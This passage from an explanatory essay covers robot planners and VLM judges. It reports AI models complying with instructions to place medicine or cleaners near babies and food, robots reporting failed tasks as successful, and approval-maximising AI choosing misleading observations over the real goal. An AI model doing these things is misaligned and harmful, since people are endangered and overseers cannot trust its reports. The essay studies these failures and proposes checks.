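| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

In the remaining cases, the robot failed for some other reason, such as missing its grip. The table covers reworded instructions, which might call an object "the brown shape" or add an innocent reason for the request. The overall rate of harm was almost the same with plain instructions (37.5%) as with reworded ones (37.4%).

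The models did worst with poisons. When asked to put closed medicine bottles or cleaning products next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten, they complied and caused the harm in 61.1% of cases. They mentioned the hazard in only 7.8%. Across all hazards, in about half of the cases where the models caused harm, they didn't mention the danger or the victim.

Claude Fable 5.2 made a different kind of mistake. In about two thirds of its harmful cases, it identified a danger, tried to work around it and caused the harm anyway. Once it placed a bottle of medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby". That precaution guards against a collision, but the bottle was dangerous because the baby might put it in its mouth.

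These results are strong evidence that a model can have knowledge about a hazard and not use it, but the size of that gap is less certain. Chang and colleagues asked about risk only in hazardous scenes, so a model that labeled everything risky would have scored 100%. The simulator also counts a dangerous arrangement as harm whether or not an injury would follow, though a baby, for example, may well fail to open a medicine bottle.

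### The pointers problem

Even a perfect judge of hazards would need to know whose idea of a hazard to apply. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly. Whether soup is safe to eat is a latent variable. People see its colour, smell it and remember when they cooked it, but they care about whether it will make them ill.

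Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place somewhere that the pictures don't show. He would rank it level with an otherwise similar world without the genocide, although he would much prefer the second. The same difficulty can be written in symbols. If Z is what a person cares about, u(Z) is how much they value it and o is what the AI shows them, their approval depends on

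E[u(Z) | o]

which is their best estimate of the value given what they have seen. An AI that searches for the highest approval will find the o that produces the highest estimate, and this may not come with the best Z. For the soup, it might be a spotless photograph of a box with a loose lid. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up post, connects this with Goodhart's law. In the form the post uses, the law says that an approximate measure of what people value is almost never good enough once something optimises it.

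The AI could aim at Z itself, but Z belongs to the person's model of the world. That model may be mistaken, and the AI's own model may have no exact counterpart to Z. Suppose a parent asks a robot to remove every hazard from a room where a toddler plays. The robot's model may have no single variable for "hazard", only the sizes of objects, the width of a child's throat and the doses at which substances become poisonous. If different minds share most concepts, as Wentworth expects, translating between the two models will be easier, but it won't correct the parent's mistakes.

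The parent may not know that a swallowed button battery can burn a child's throat. The robot should still remove the battery, because the parent cares more about the child than about any list of dangerous things. If the parent wrongly believes that the child's inhaler is dangerous, the same reasoning implies that the robot should leave it within reach, yet most people wouldn't want a robot to overrule them about their own child's medicine. The parent has probably also never decided how much risk makes something a hazard, and a robot that removed everything that could cause an injury would take away most of the toys.

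Physical experience would help with only part of this. A robot could learn that batteries cause burns by testing them in salt water, but it couldn't learn from any physical test how many bruises the parent will accept in return for a climbing frame.

Gumbsch and colleagues found a small practical example of the problem. They had one VLM rewrite a judge's instructions until the judge's answers matched a few demonstrations. Some of the rewritten instructions misdescribed the scene, such as one that called a blue stick red, but they made the judge more accurate, apparently because the words matched what it "saw". A person who checked only whether the instructions were true would have rejected them.

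### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to test the result physically. The robot can fill the container with water, close it and hold it upside down over the sink. In the planner example, it could test the accepted plans in order, starting with the one the planner ranks first. Even if all 18 bad plans ranked above the good ones, it would have a sealed container by the nineteenth attempt. The test takes time and creates some washing-up, and holding a container upside down for ten seconds won't reveal a leak that takes all night to appear. Some hazards can't be tested this way at all, since nobody can give a baby a suspected poison to find out whether it is harmful.

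Robots need some check of this kind because their own reports of success can be unreliable. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) found that, of the simulated attempts a robot had reported as successful, 47.6% had failed in one task and 31.8% in another. Sensors in the arm and gripper may reveal some failures that a camera misses. Four of Navasardyan and colleagues' sources include force or sound recordings, but none of the 13 judges used them.

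Another option is to ask the person. Wan and colleagues describe human judgement as the closest measure of what somebody intended, but also as slow and expensive. KnowNo, a system in their survey, limits its requests by asking for help only when more than one action still seems plausible. That works if the robot can detect its own uncertainty. The models that put medicine next to babies mostly showed no sign of uncertainty, so they would probably not have asked. The person also needs to see the right evidence. Someone shown a photograph of the closed box can't tell whether it leaks, and may approve it for the same reason the judge did.

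Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If a second judge had the same error rates as the one in the example, but independent errors, about 90 good plans and 0.4 bad ones would pass both, so only 0.4% of accepted plans would fail. If the second judge instead accepted half of the 18 bad plans that the first accepted, about 9% would fail. Real judges seem closer to the worse case. Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three best judges by majority vote and scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly tasks the vote scored 0.55. All three judges had the same images, which often didn't show whether the parts had fitted together. Adding a judge that used audio to detect the click of the lid would probably help more than adding another that used the same photograph.

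Developers can also make a single judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a VLM gave too many false passes when it answered yes or no, and far fewer when a pass required a "yes" probability above 0.8. With their rewritten instructions, Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false passes on the can task from 26.1% to zero on the demonstrations they used, but the share of true successes the judge recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. This trade-off suits a planner with hundreds of candidates, since it needs only one plan that works, better than a robot that has one container and keeps opening it to try again.

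Practice in simulation takes few resources, and the simulator records whether each attempt really succeeded. Simulation can also help correct a judge's errors. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, made new images and had Robometer score those instead. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts, and training no longer made them clearly more common. In the stacking task, wrong-cube failures fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

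Simulation can teach a robot only about the properties that the simulator includes. The objects in Chang and colleagues' simulator are rigid and have no contents, temperature or damage. The researchers therefore left out hazards such as chemical burns and gas leaks, and a robot that practised there could not learn that a cracked jar leaks. Some developers use learned world models instead of simulators, but Wan and colleagues point out that these can show a task succeeding when the real robot would have failed.

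Whatever the remedy, it makes sense to test a judge on the robot's own failures before training with it. In Luo and colleagues' test, people or a simulator label between 120 and 512 early attempts, and the researchers then check whether the judge scores any type of failure above the attempts that failure could replace. One training run takes 5,040 attempts, so the check adds fairly little work. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although the researchers made two of them after training.

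### Whether understanding the instruction is enough

Someone could object that a capable language model already understands such instructions well enough. Asked how to store soup in a sealed container, a current model will explain gaskets, advise leaving room for expansion in the freezer and warn against sealing the container while the soup is hot, and it would never suggest a colander. The planner in the example seems stupid by comparison, since 900 of its 1,000 plans don't work.

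This is a good objection to the numbers in the example. If the model understood enough for 900 of its 1,000 plans to work, the same judge would accept 855 good plans and two bad ones, and a random choice among those would fail about once in 430 attempts. A model that just proposed one sensible plan and carried it out would usually succeed.

The two bad plans still matter if the system looks for the plan that takes the least effort. Reinforcement learning can also change which plans a model proposes. A model may understand "sealed" very well at first and then be rewarded thousands of times for lids that only look closed. Afterwards, it may still define the word correctly but propose plans that leave the container unsealed. Similarly, GPT-6 Luna called 95.6% of Chang and colleagues' instructions risky but refused only 12.8% of them.

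The stronger models in that study did much better, which partly supports the objection. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused about 90% of the time when the plain instruction revealed the harm, but only a little over half the time when the picture alone revealed it. Reminding all 12 models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings also helped, raising refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and reducing harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Developers could go further and have a model answer the question about risk before every action, but they would first need to find out how often it would refuse harmless requests, such as closing an ordinary microwave.

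Better models may eventually handle hazards as well as they describe them, but they still won't be able to see from above whether a lid is airtight. A model with a good understanding of the instruction would therefore test the box by turning it upside down over the sink before putting it in anybody's bag.
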